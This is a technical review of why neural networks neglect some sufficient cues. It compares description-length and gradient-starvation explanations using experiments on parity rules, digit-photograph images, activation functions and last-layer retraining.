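*Neural Redshift* (2024), a study of untrained networks, proposed that the preference for simple functions comes from parts of a network's design. These include the activation function, which is the non-linear step between layers, and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Teney, Jiang and colleagues later tested the role of the activation function in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing it. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The researchers let theirs take almost any shape by drawing it as about 50 connected points. They repeatedly trained a new network with the current shape, measured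 its performance on validation data, and adjusted the shape to improve that performance.

In one test, Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, as Shah and colleagues had done, but with ten classes. Both halves indicated the class. Networks with ReLU relied entirely on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Teney and colleagues then optimised one activation function for recognising the digit and another for recognising the photograph. Networks trained on the same images with the second function relied much more on the photograph.

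This result suggests that gradient descent alone does not determine which cue is easier. However, the team had optimised the activation function on images in which only the photograph was informative, and this indirectly supplied information about which cue to use. The networks also never recognised photographs as well as a network trained on images where the digit was uninformative. With enough further training, the networks relied mainly on the digit again.

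The activation function affected more than shortcuts. Teney and colleagues found that on 16 tabular datasets, such as credit records, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and new activation functions closed the gap. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training inputs. The complexity of the most accurate networks varied across these datasets. For ordinary image classification, the new functions helped very little, and those that started as ReLU ended up close to a commonly used smooth version of it.

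### Parity rules: short to state but hard to learn

A parity rule depends on whether a hidden set of positions in a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. Flipping the digit at any one of those positions reverses the answer, so a network that has found only some of them can do no better than guess. Paren trained fully connected networks and transformers on parity rules in which half the positions mattered, and varied the length of the string to control how hard the rule was to learn.

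Some of the results fit the compression theory well. Both types of network reliably learned the rule for 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings, and answered correctly on the rest. They could have memorised the training labels, but that would take about 8,000 bits, while naming the eight hidden positions takes about 14.

Other results show that the number of bits needed to state a rule is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Going from 16-bit to 22-bit strings adds fewer than six bits to the description, but the fully connected networks needed ten times as many examples. Paren suggests that measures of simplicity will usually agree outside carefully constructed functions. Parity is an exception because networks need many examples to learn it despite its short description.

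Training time matters too, although it does not appear in the formula. The table shows how well transformers learned the rule for 18-bit strings. Networks in the middle column all trained for 10,000 steps, while those in the last column trained for a number of steps proportional to the size of the training set.

| Training examples | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, steps proportional to data |
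|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.1% | 100% |

With 8,000 examples, both columns used the same number of steps, so the difference of about five points reflects variation between runs. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformers also scored only about 51% on their training data, so they had not yet learned any rule, let alone settled on a simpler one. A defender of the compression theory can reply that it describes where training ends up, but developers often stop training long before that.

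Paren also tested competing parity cues. In one experiment, an 8-bit cue matched the label 85% of the time, while the length and reliability of the other cue varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both types of network used the better cue in every case, as the theory predicts.

A harder experiment combined five short cues, each right 60% of the time, with one longer cue that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both types of network fitted about 99.9% of the data but had trouble using the perfect cue once it had 10 or more bits (14 when the weak cues had only two bits each). When every training example was new, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse, even after 100,000 steps and more than 25 million examples.

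Stating a 14-bit parity rule takes fewer than 12 bits if the receiver already knows it is a parity rule. Better predictions would save at least that many bits within a few dozen examples. If networks chose the shortest rule in this sense, they would have used the perfect cue. The theory can only explain the result if a rule's complexity reflects how hard it is for a particular network to learn.

### Simplicity depends on the learner

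Which rule is simplest can depend on the network. Transformers did better with unreliable parity cues than fully connected networks did, but worse with long ones. Network design may not be the only reason for the difference, because Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the other networks and used weight decay, which the others did not. The contrast between LSTMs and transformers in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* is another example of simplicity varying by network.

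Teney and colleagues optimised a network's activation function for addition modulo 27, where the answer returns to zero after 26. The function came to resemble a sine wave. Both the sine wave and the task repeat, so the task is simple for a network with this activation function. These networks learned it about ten times faster than ReLU networks.

Marty and colleagues' method already answers this, since they define L relative to a learning algorithm and measure it by training that algorithm. This makes the theory testable but limits what it can predict, because researchers have to list the cues in advance, isolate each one and train networks on it. They can do that with coloured digits, but not with photographs whose cues nobody has fully identified.

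### Had the slab data passed the crossover?

The noisy version of Shah and colleagues' slab experiment looks like a counterexample, because the networks kept using the linear coordinate even when the slabs were more accurate. According to the theory, the networks should have switched to the slabs once the training set was large enough.

The linear coordinate is uninformative on 10% of examples, which are identifiable because their values are close to zero. Encoding the labels with the linear rule therefore takes one bit for each of those examples and none for the others, an average of 0.1 bits per example. For the 50,000 training examples in the main slab experiments, this adds up to 5,000 bits. The theory is consistent with the result only if learning a slab rule takes at least 5,000 bits more than learning the linear one, which would put the crossover at 50,000 examples or more.

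That is possible. If a network trained only on slabs guessed until it had seen 5,000 examples and then answered perfectly, the slab rule's length, measured from the learning curve, would be 5,000 bits. The objection therefore depends on whether networks can learn the slabs from less than about a tenth of the training data. Networks learned the slabs from a full training set but were much less accurate in Shah and colleagues' small-data experiment, which suggests that slab rules need a lot of data.

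The networks memorised most of the examples on which the linear coordinate failed. This also fits the theory, since memorising a two-way label takes about one bit. Before the crossover, the shortest description is a simple rule with a list of exceptions. A direct test would be to train networks on slabs alone with a tenth of the data. If they reached nearly 100% accuracy, that would mean the crossover had already passed and the theory was wrong in this case.

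### Measuring complexity in the two-group study

In the two-group study, both operations fit the training data perfectly, so the theory predicts that networks will tend to learn the simpler group's operation. But no measure of a group's complexity consistently matched which operation they learned.

One measure the researchers tried uses the sizes of the basic sets of matrices that can represent a group's elements. These sizes are fixed for each group. S4 has sizes 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, while A4×Z2 has six of size 1 and two of size 3. The measure raises each size to a chosen power and adds the results, with a lower total meaning a simpler group. Using cubes, the total is 64 for S4 and 60 for A4×Z2, and any other power above two gives the same order. The measure therefore ranks A4×Z2 as simpler, but networks learned S4 far more often.

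A defender of the theory can reply that the complexity of the trained network matters more than that of the group. The researchers measured the network's complexity using the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the local learning coefficient, which describes how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low.

The coefficient λ is defined using the weight settings near those of a trained network that raise the loss by at most a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Suppose a network has two weights, and u and v are their distances from their best values.

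- If the loss rises by u² + v², the permitted settings form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1.
- If the loss rises by u² and v has no effect, they form a strip with a width proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2.
- If the loss rises by only u⁴ and v has no effect, the strip's width is proportional to the fourth root of ε, so λ is 1/4.

A low coefficient can mean that the network has unused weights or that it tolerates errors in the weights it uses. A longer rule that tolerates errors can therefore have a lower coefficient than a shorter rule that does not.

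The learning coefficient also helps with a mathematical objection to the compression theory. The classical theory of description length assumes that every setting of the weights gives a different function, which isn't true of neural networks. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling all the weights (and any constant term) leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Urdshals and colleagues proved that a two-part code exists for such models whose length exceeds the ideal by about λ log n for n examples, where λ is the learning coefficient. The proof assumes independent examples from a source that the network can represent exactly, and it doesn't cover the path of gradient descent.

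They also compared estimates of the coefficient with how far they could compress the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights, before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher coefficients were generally less compressible. When compression meant storing each weight less precisely, the relationship was nearly linear for much of training. This is useful evidence that the estimates measure something real, because nobody knows the true coefficients of models this large.

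In the two-group study, both measures partly predicted what the networks had learned. Networks that learned S4 tended to have smaller weights and lower learning coefficients than networks that learned A4×Z2. Networks that learned neither group typically had higher coefficients still. In the runs with S5 and A5×Z2, the coefficient dropped sharply just as a network learned one of the groups.

These results are in the direction the compression theory predicts, since networks more often learned the group with the simpler solutions. But many networks that learned neither group also had low coefficients. The researchers suspect these networks had found other simple rules that do not correspond to any group. The coefficient was also highly correlated with the final training loss, which was moderately correlated with the weight norm, so the researchers could not tell which of these properties, if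 any, explained the preference for S4.

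## Second explanation: the cue learned first removes the pressure to learn the rest

A network may also neglect a sufficient cue because it learned another one sooner. Training changes the weights in response to errors, so once the network can avoid most errors by using one cue, little error remains to drive learning about the others. If this explanation is right, which cue the network uses depends on how quickly it learns each one, and the length of a rule matters only if it affects that speed.

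### Learning from errors

Psychologists described a similar effect in animals in the 1960s. Leon Kamin first taught rats that a noise preceded an electric shock, then presented the noise together with a light before each shock. The rats later showed little fear of the light alone, while rats that had skipped the first stage feared it strongly. Psychologists call this blocking. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it with a formula in which all the cues present on a trial share one error:

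change in V_i = α_i × β × (λ − total V)

V_i is the strength of the animal's association between cue i and the shock, α_i is how noticeable the cue is, β is a learning rate, and λ is the highest total association strength the shock can support. When the noise alone has raised the total to λ, the error is zero, so the light gains no strength. If both cues are present from the start, they divide λ in proportion to how noticeable they are.

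Cues in a neural network share an error in a similar way. Under the logistic loss, the learning signal is 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the score. It falls from 0.5 at a score of 0 to about 0.007 at a score of 5, so a cue that raises the score to 5 leaves the other cues with a signal about 75 times weaker than at the start. The signal never reaches zero, so training can keep raising the score, but more and more slowly.

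### How two cues divide the score

Suppose cues A and B always agree, but A is twice as strong. Positive examples have inputs of 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and negative examples have −1 and −0.5. In a network with one layer, each training step changes the weight on A twice as much as the weight on B, so if both weights start at zero, A's weight is always twice B's. A's input is also twice as large, so A contributes four times as much to the score as B.

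A second layer can make the division far more unequal. Suppose that each cue has its own path through the network, with two equal weights in a row, and call their product the path's effective weight. Each weight's step is proportional to the other weight in the path, so an effective weight grows in proportion to its current size:

- growth rate of A's effective weight = 2 × signal × A's effective weight
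- growth rate of B's effective weight = 1 × signal × B's effective weight

If both effective weights start at 0.001, A's weight must grow 5,000-fold to reach 5. In that time, B's weight grows only by a factor of about 71, the square root of 5,000, and reaches 0.07. A then contributes 5 to the score and B contributes about 0.035, a ratio of about 141 to 1. With smaller starting weights, A takes longer to reach 5 and the ratio is even more unequal.

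| Starting effective weight | B's weight when A's reaches 5 | Split of the score between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 14 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.07 | 141 to 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.007 | 1,414 to 1 |

The fading signal then makes the imbalance permanent. If the signal had stayed at 0.5, B's weight would have reached 5 in twice the time A's took. With the logistic loss, A's weight would have to reach 1,000 before B's reached 1, and the signal would vanish long before that.

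Shuffling B leaves every answer correct in both the one-layer and two-layer networks, so accuracy does not distinguish them. But shuffling lowers the one-layer network's score from 5 to 3 on half the examples, while the two-layer network's score falls only from about 5.04 to 4.96. Shah and colleagues' slab networks resembled the two-layer network, since their raw scores barely changed when the slabs were random.

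The 141-to-1 split depends on the paths being separate. Suppose instead that A and B both feed one hidden unit, which has a single outgoing weight. As A drives up the outgoing weight, B also learns faster, because its signal passes through the same weight. The steps for the two incoming weights stay in the ratio 2 to 1, and if the starting weights are tiny, the split returns to almost exactly 4 to 1. A two-layer network could therefore behave either way, depending on whether different hidden units come to respond to different cues.

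Early advantages can also become permanent when two pathways compete to learn the same features. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes networks with two pathways and only linear steps. When researchers blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs (passes through the training data), the other pathway learned every feature. Blocking the same pathway midway through training affected only the four features the network had not yet learned, and blocking it from epoch 750 to 900 had a negligible effect.

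### The gradient starvation theorem

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the team shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate them by a narrow margin, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Changing the optimiser or the network's design did not restore the curve.

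Their theorem concerns a linearised network, one so wide that its weights hardly move in training and its output is approximately a linear function of them. They decompose the network's behaviour on the training data into "features", each with a strength s. A feature in this sense is a pattern across many weights and examples, not a property like colour. The network's response to a feature, z, measures how much that feature contributes to the scores. For two coupled features, where feature 1 is the stronger, they proved that

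dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

The asterisk marks the value at the end of training. Strengthening feature 1 therefore lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. In a numerical illustration with two training examples, the team raised the strength of feature 1 from 2 to 6 while keeping feature 2 at 2, and the response to feature 2 fell.

The proof assumes two labels, the logistic loss with weight decay, and weak coupling between the features. Weight decay helps explain the result because a feature of strength s needs a weight of z/s to produce a response of size z. A stronger feature therefore produces the same response with a smaller penalty.

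A linearised network trained with weight decay has only one best setting of its weights, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. Despite its name, the theorem therefore does not depend on which feature the network learns first, and a head start for feature 2 would make no lasting difference.

The theorem also does not cover the example with strengths 1 and 0.5, because it applies only when the cues' strengths vary separately across examples. The training examples there are identical apart from their sign, so the decomposition finds a single feature that blends A and B. However, Pezeshki and colleagues ran their experiments on ordinary networks whose weights move freely. Their remedy, a penalty on large scores called spectral decoupling, worked in those networks as they had predicted.

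### Neurons that align early

A different theorem covers networks whose weights do move and whose hidden units can specialise. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights, trained with the logistic loss. It assumes that each hidden unit's outgoing weight starts at the same size as its incoming weights taken together, and that training proceeds in infinitely small steps.

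While the weights are tiny, every score is close to zero and every example has a signal of 0.5. The hidden units therefore do not yet affect one another. How fast a unit grows depends on the direction v of its incoming weights, through the quantity

G(v) = average over the examples of 0.5 × φ(v, x) × y

Here x is the input, y is the label (+1 or −1) and φ is the unit's activity. G measures how well that activity agrees with the label. Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that by the end of this early phase, some units point in directions that maximize the absolute value of G, and all the others have negligible weights. The number of these directions depends on the data, not on the network's width. The units stay grouped by direction as the weights grow to a moderate size.

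This resembles the race between separate paths, because units in the best directions grow exponentially faster than the rest. But it does not always make a network neglect a cue. For cues of strength 1 and 0.5, the direction that maximises G weights both in that proportion, which gives a split of 4 to 1. Neglect is more likely when one cue is banded like Shah and colleagues' slabs, because bands with opposite labels partly cancel and a single unit gains less from the cue.

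For general data, the theorem covers only the early part of training. Tsoy and Konstantinov extended it to the end of training for one kind of data. In this data, positive examples lie near two opposite points on one axis and negative examples lie near two opposite points on another, so no straight line separates the two classes. They showed that a network of any width continues to behave like one with four hidden units if the points are symmetric and the four-unit network's training converges.

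Early alignment can also leave a network with errors that it never corrects. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* argues that with enough training examples, a network may settle on a simpler function that does not fit all of them, even though it has enough weights to fit them all. This greatly improves its performance on new data. Gradient starvation alone cannot explain this, because the remaining errors still supply a signal. The errors remain because the hidden units have reached a setting from which small steps no longer help.

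### What a network depends on after unlimited training

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues proved a result about the end of training that covers a much wider range of data than Shah and colleagues' theorem. It requires that exactly one coordinate separate the two labels with a single threshold and that at least one other separate them with a more complicated boundary. The coordinates must also vary independently among examples with the same label.

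The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is infinitely wide. Morwani and colleagues assume that training takes infinitely small steps, starts from weights spread randomly in all directions, and converges. Its final score is then proportional to

max(0, 1 + γx₁) − max(0, 1 − γx₁)

where x₁ is the simple coordinate and γ, which must be at least 1, is its smallest distance from the threshold. No other coordinate appears in the formula, however many there are.

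The proof uses an earlier result that such a network converges to a maximum-margin classifier. For weights of a given total size, this classifier makes the lowest score on any training example as high as possible. The simple coordinate gives higher scores for the same amount of weight. The argument doesn't depend on the order in which the network learns the cues, so the theorem is closer to the first explanation, with the size of the weights as the measure of simplicity.

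The team also proved a narrower result for wide networks whose weights barely change during training. It applies only when there are many coordinates and the simple one is at least seven times as large as each of the others. It shows that the network's answers depend on the simple coordinate alone, but doesn't show this for its raw scores.

Morwani and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in photographs from Imagenette, a small collection with ten classes. They used a pretrained image network with fixed weights to turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers, and trained a network with one hidden layer on these. They identified the few directions in this 2,048-dimensional space that most affected the trained network's output, then swapped parts of the input between images.

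| Dataset | Directions picked out | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with all other directions swapped | Accuracy with the chosen directions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93% | 90% | 50% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 80% | 76% | 9% |
| Water birds and land birds | 3 | 92% | 91% | 63% |

A second network trained without these directions still did well, so the first had neglected useful information. It still made some use of the other directions, since swapping them changed the raw scores by 25% to 34%. The theorem predicts no change, but it applies only to unlimited training.

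### Watching the learning signal fade

*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) also measures the decline in the signal directly, in networks that combine several kinds of data, including images, about items linked in a graph. It tracks the size of the gradient, which determines the training step, for the part of the network that reads the images. When the images had their own route to the answer, their gradient rose at first, then faded as the dominant kind of data reduced the shared error. The gradient lasted when the network used a component designed to protect each kind of data from this competition.

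That comparison is good evidence that starvation happens in practice. The images also lost their gradient when everything had to pass through shared layers, but the researchers attribute this to the shared layers weakening the gradient on its way back, which is a separate effect from starvation.

Memorisation can also weaken the training signal for learning a rule. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) considers transformers in which an attention layer chooses the relevant parts of the input and a later layer turns them into an answer. The later layer can memorise the training examples before the attention layer has found the right parts. The paper proves that the attention layer's gradient has an upper limit proportional to the square root of the loss. If memorisation reduces the loss 100-fold and nothing else in the formula changes, the limit falls 10-fold.

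The same may have happened in Shah and colleagues' noisy slab experiment. If the network memorised the training examples that the linear coordinate misclassified, that would have removed the signal for learning the slabs.

Slow learning alone is weaker evidence of starvation, which also requires one cue to slow the learning of another. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that grammatical patterns starve patterns of meaning in transformers. It approximates the loss near its minimum as a bowl that is steep in the directions related to grammar and shallow in those related to meaning, so grammar dominates each training step. In such a bowl, however, progress in one direction does not affect progress in another, so the network would learn meaning just as slowly if it never learned any grammar.

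### Giving the harder cue a head start

The two explanations can predict different results when a network learns the harder cue first. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses more generally whether the order of events in training affects the final network. It lists early features that "kill gradients" as a reason it might, but takes no firm position on how often it does.

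In the separate-path example, suppose that only B is present until its effective weight is 10 and the score is 5. A, which is twice as strong as B, then appears with an effective weight of 0.001. By the time B's weight has doubled and the score is 10, A's weight is still only 0.004, so B has blocked A.

If every rule has a fixed length, the shortest-rule explanation predicts that the network will eventually return to the simpler cue. But Marty and colleagues define length relative to the learner, and they suggest that pretraining shortens complex rules because the network already contains part of the structure they need. By that definition, B has almost no length for a network that has already learned it, so continuing to use B would fit both explanations.

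Shah and colleagues' networks first learned to classify using slabs, then began to use a linear coordinate as well when it became available. This would not have happened if learning the first cue had completely blocked learning the second. Shared layers may explain why the blocking was incomplete. If A and B feed the same hidden unit, A at first supplies about two-thirds of any further rise in the score, even after B has had a head start. Scimeca and colleagues' networks also shifted from shape towards colour, but only after random changes to their weights, which may have brought back errors and so restored the training signal.

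*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a more direct test of learning order. The researchers trained networks on an easy and a hard feature, either together or one after the other, and measured how much of the variation in the networks' activations each feature explained. Learning the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two, but the easy feature still explained more of the variation. Learning the easy feature first made little difference, since networks trained on both together also learned it first.

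Learning order therefore explains only part of the imbalance in that experiment. The test has two weaknesses as a comparison of the explanations. The networks had to learn both features, so neither was redundant, and variation in the activations shows how a network encodes a feature rather than whether it uses it. The easy feature also had a head start, because a linear probe could read it from the network before training with at least 98% accuracy.

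### Training long after the errors are gone

If the network learned the simpler cue first, very long training does not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the network will keep favoring that cue. In this explanation, when the cues have separate paths through the network, the split between them becomes more unequal as the score rises. The shortest-rule explanation also predicts that the network will not adopt a second perfect cue.

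The experiments match this shared prediction. In Pezeshki and colleagues' crescent experiment, longer training did not produce a curved boundary. In Morwani and colleagues' networks with freely moving weights, the first layer came to depend on fewer directions towards the end of training. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a standard image classifier on digits joined to photographs. At intervals, they tested how well a new linear classifier could identify the photograph from the last layer's activations. Accuracy was low on test images that paired each photograph with a digit from any class, and they concluded that the preference for the digit grew stronger towards the end of training.

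Long training is more informative when a network first fits the data with a longer rule. In what researchers call grokking, some networks memorise their training examples and then, long after their training error has reached zero, begin to answer new examples correctly. The shortest-rule explanation would predict this if the general rule is shorter than the memorised list. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* mentions sudden changes like grokking as a reason early learning might not matter in the end.

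A defender of the starvation explanation can reply that the signal shrinks but never disappears, and that weight decay keeps exerting pressure as the loss falls. *Grokking as Structural Inference* similarly attributes the long delay to starvation. On this account, starvation affects how long a network uses its first rule, but something else determines whether it eventually stops using it.

### Fitting a network without gradients

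If networks ignore the other cues because gradients shrink once the first cue is learned, they should ignore them less when trained without gradients. One could test this by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the data.

The two-cue example is simple enough to calculate. Suppose the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. Half of all one-layer networks answer every training example correctly, and about 70% of those follow A, the stronger cue, when A and B conflict. With separate two-layer paths, the figure is about 64%. Gradient descent from small equal weights always produces a network that follows A. Choosing at random among the networks that fit the training data therefore also favours A, but much less strongly. Adding the second layer weakens this bias in random selection but makes the bias of gradient descent more extreme.

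In this example, most of the neglect comes from how gradient descent updates the weights. The example may not be typical, because A and B differ only in strength. A rule based on a straight boundary and one based on several bands could differ far more in how often random weights produce them.

*Neural Redshift* provides indirect evidence for the opposing view. The researchers placed handwritten digits beside a band of colour and trained networks to predict a number proportional to both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. They varied the activation function and multiplied its input by a constant, which mimics changing the size of the weights without side effects on training. When a network's design favoured simple functions even before training, the network relied on the colour. This links the choice of cue to a preference that exists without gradient descent, but the researchers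 still used gradient descent to train every network they compared.

The prediction that neglect weakens without gradients still needs a direct test. An experiment could use random search to find networks that fit data with two sufficient cues of unequal complexity, then apply the conflict test to them. It would have to be very small, because in the earlier example a random search would need about a million attempts to find the 20-bit rule and about a billion billion to find the 60-bit rule.

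### Separating speed from length

Most experiments cannot distinguish between the explanations because short rules are usually also quick to learn. Marty and colleagues measure length by counting training examples, while starvation depends on the number and size of training steps. In their coloured-digit tasks, however, both explanations probably rank the cues in the same order.

Researchers could strengthen a cue without changing its rule, for example by making a coloured patch brighter. The rule would take the same number of words to state, but a network would learn it faster. Pezeshki and colleagues' numerical illustration varied a feature's strength in this way, and the response to the weaker feature fell as the other became stronger. This counts against explanations based on the length of a verbal rule, but not against those based on the size of the weights, because a stronger cue needs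 smaller weights.

Changing the optimiser is another way to test this explanation, because it can change the speed of learning without changing which rules are possible. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares the rules that networks learn under different optimisers. Shah and colleagues found that the optimiser made no difference on the slab data, but the linear coordinate there was so much easier to learn that networks may have learned it first at any plausible speed.

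Parity rules most clearly separate the effect of description length from that of learning speed, because they are short to state but slow to learn. Paren's networks often failed to use a perfect parity cue when several easier but unreliable cues were present. That favours an explanation based on speed, although the cues also differed in reliability. A cleaner experiment would pair a parity cue with another perfect cue that takes longer to describe but is quick to learn, such as a weighted sum of many inputs with arbitrary weights. Networks would use the weighted sum if the starvation explanation is right, and parity if description length determines which cue they use.

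## The opposing view: the other cues are learned but not used

Both explanations imply that a network learns little about the cues it neglects. Some researchers argue instead that the earlier layers often encode several cues, and that the network appears to ignore most of them only because its last layer gives them little weight. To score each label, the last layer of a classifier multiplies each number it receives from the earlier layers by a weight and adds the results. If they are right, developers could get the network to use the other cues by changing a small fraction of its weights.

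### How much of an unused cue survives training

In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen created images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images in which two of these properties always agreed, so either was sufficient. They then trained linear probes on images in which the properties varied independently. When colour and shape had agreed in training, a probe could decode colour almost perfectly from AlexNet but was much less accurate on shape. When shape and texture had agreed, shape was easier to decode than texture.

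The unused cue was still partly readable, but this alone does not show that the network learned it, because random weights also preserve a lot of information about an image. In another experiment, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. Probes on one layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter with more than 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 4.3%. Training sometimes made a sufficient cue harder to read. After training on images in which colour and shape agreed, shape was less readable than in an untrained network in two of the three AlexNet layers tested.

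A second experiment used strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string contained an easy cue that a single layer can extract. The other half contained a harder cue that depended on whether two particular digits differed. This harder cue matched the label 90% of the time. Probes could detect the easy cue fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could detect the harder one reliably only when the network was using it. More flexible probes did little better. A probe could still recover an individual digit with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept much of the raw information without combining it into the cue.

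### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, were more optimistic. They trained networks on the pictures of water birds and land birds, varying how often the background matched the bird. They tested the networks on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. The table shows each network's accuracy on the group of test pictures where it was least accurate.

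| Background matched the bird in training | Accuracy with ordinary backgrounds | Accuracy with grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

In the last row, the bird was redundant throughout training, yet the network classified birds well once the background was gone. The network behaved somewhat like the fallback rule, in which B decides the answer when A is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so the bird contributed to the score even when the background outweighed it.

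However, these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they probably encoded birds from the start. The result shows that a network can keep an existing ability and connect it to new labels even when another cue would suffice, but not that it would have learned to recognise birds from these pictures alone.

The team therefore trained other networks from random weights, on images with a handwritten zero or one in the top half. The bottom half contained a harder cue: a handwritten seven or nine, a coat or dress, or a photo of a car or truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks followed the top digit and scored 0% on the hardest group of conflicting images. The researchers then kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer to identify the bottom half, using images in which the halves varied independently.

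A retrained last layer is a linear probe, so its accuracy measures what the earlier layers encode. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of networks trained on the top digits alone, to find out how much of that accuracy came from learning the bottom half.

| Bottom half | Trained on top digits only | Trained on both halves, which always agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or nine | 92.5% | 99% |
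| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same |

Most of the accuracy came from general-purpose features, since a network that had never seen a coat could be adapted to recognise one with 92% accuracy. Only the networks trained on images with a seven or nine in the bottom half clearly encoded more than this baseline. For cars and trucks, the case Shah and colleagues studied, the comparison gives no evidence that the networks learned anything from the photographs. When the top digit was right only 95% or 99% of the time, the networks encoded all three harder cues better than the baseline did, but those cues were no longer redundant because they could be used to classify images where the digit was wrong.

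Retraining also supplies information that the original training data lacked. The new last layer learns from images where the cues disagree and the label follows the harder one. Successful retraining therefore shows that a network is easy to repair with the right data, but it gives little evidence about which cue the network used before.

### Many copies of the easy cue

In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks make many copies of simple cues and few of complex ones, which would explain why the last layer favours one cue even if the earlier layers encode both. They trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten 1s from 5s, with most 1s on reddish backgrounds and most 5s on greenish backgrounds. Of the 32 inputs to its last layer, 26 were more than 90% correlated with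 colour and only four with shape, although shape predicted the label better.

Copies matter because they reduce the sum of squared weights the last layer needs to use a cue. To get a contribution of 1 from a single number, the layer needs a weight of 1, whose square is 1. To get the same contribution from 26 copies of that number, it needs a weight of only 1/26 on each, and the squares add up to 1/26. Addepalli and colleagues proved that when one cue has d copies and an equally strong cue has one, the maximum-margin classifier gives every number the same weight, so the copied cue contributes d times as much to the score. Making d copies of a cue has the same effect as making it stronger by a factor of √d.

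By the same reasoning, 26 copies of colour and four of shape would split the score 6.5 to 1. Colour would decide most conflicts between the two, but shape would still supply about 13% of the score. In Shah and colleagues' slab experiments, randomising the slabs barely changed the scores. Copying can explain this only if the networks had almost no units for those slabs, which would mean they had not learned them.

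The team's remedy adds a component that predicts all the numbers entering the last layer from the network's output scores, and penalises its errors. If the scores reflected only colour, the component could not predict the numbers that encode shape, so the last layer has to give shape more weight. In the theoretical example, the penalty depends on the largest error, so 26 copies count for no more than one. Retraining the last layer this way raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 59.1% to 64.9%.

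This method needs no new examples, which avoids one objection to last-layer retraining. But in *Towards neural networks robust to distributions shifts*, a set of slides on the same work, Netrapalli notes that the method requires the network to encode varied features and the cues to vary somewhat independently. It would not help in the two-cue example, where A and B always agree, because a score based only on A is enough to reconstruct both.

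### Ten kinds of digit and photograph

Addepalli and colleagues also extended the dataset of joined digits and photographs to ten classes. Each half of the image had its own network, and both networks passed 512 numbers to a shared last layer. To test the photographs alone, the team replaced each of the digit network's 512 numbers with its average over all digits. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

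| How the team trained the network | Accuracy from photographs alone |
|---|---|
| On both halves, which always agreed | 51.9% |
| Last layer then retrained on the same images | 52.7% |
| Last layer retrained with the reconstruction penalty | 59.1% |
| Last layer retrained on images with shuffled digits | 65.1% |
| Whole network trained from the start with shuffled digits | 88.5% |

The first row shows that the photographs affected the network's answers when no digit was available. Teney and colleagues' networks, by contrast, did no better than guessing on ten-class images when only the photograph was informative. But their images still contained digits, which could mislead the network. A network that falls back on the photograph only when there is no digit would fail their test and pass the one that removes the digit. Having a separate network for the photographs may also have helped, because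 its units could not come to respond to the digits instead.

The table also shows that the last layer accounts for only part of the problem. Training on both halves left accuracy 36.6 points below the 88.5% that the same design could reach. Even retraining the last layer on images that ruled out the digit as a cue recovered only 13.2 of those points. The rest, nearly two-thirds of the shortfall, came from what the earlier layers had failed to learn. The team's best method, which also changed the earlier layers, reached 68.1%.

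Some of the 65.1% may also have nothing to do with training. The comparison doesn't include an untrained version of the photograph network, so it doesn't measure how well a new last layer would do with random features.

### The 2026 re-examination of digits and photographs

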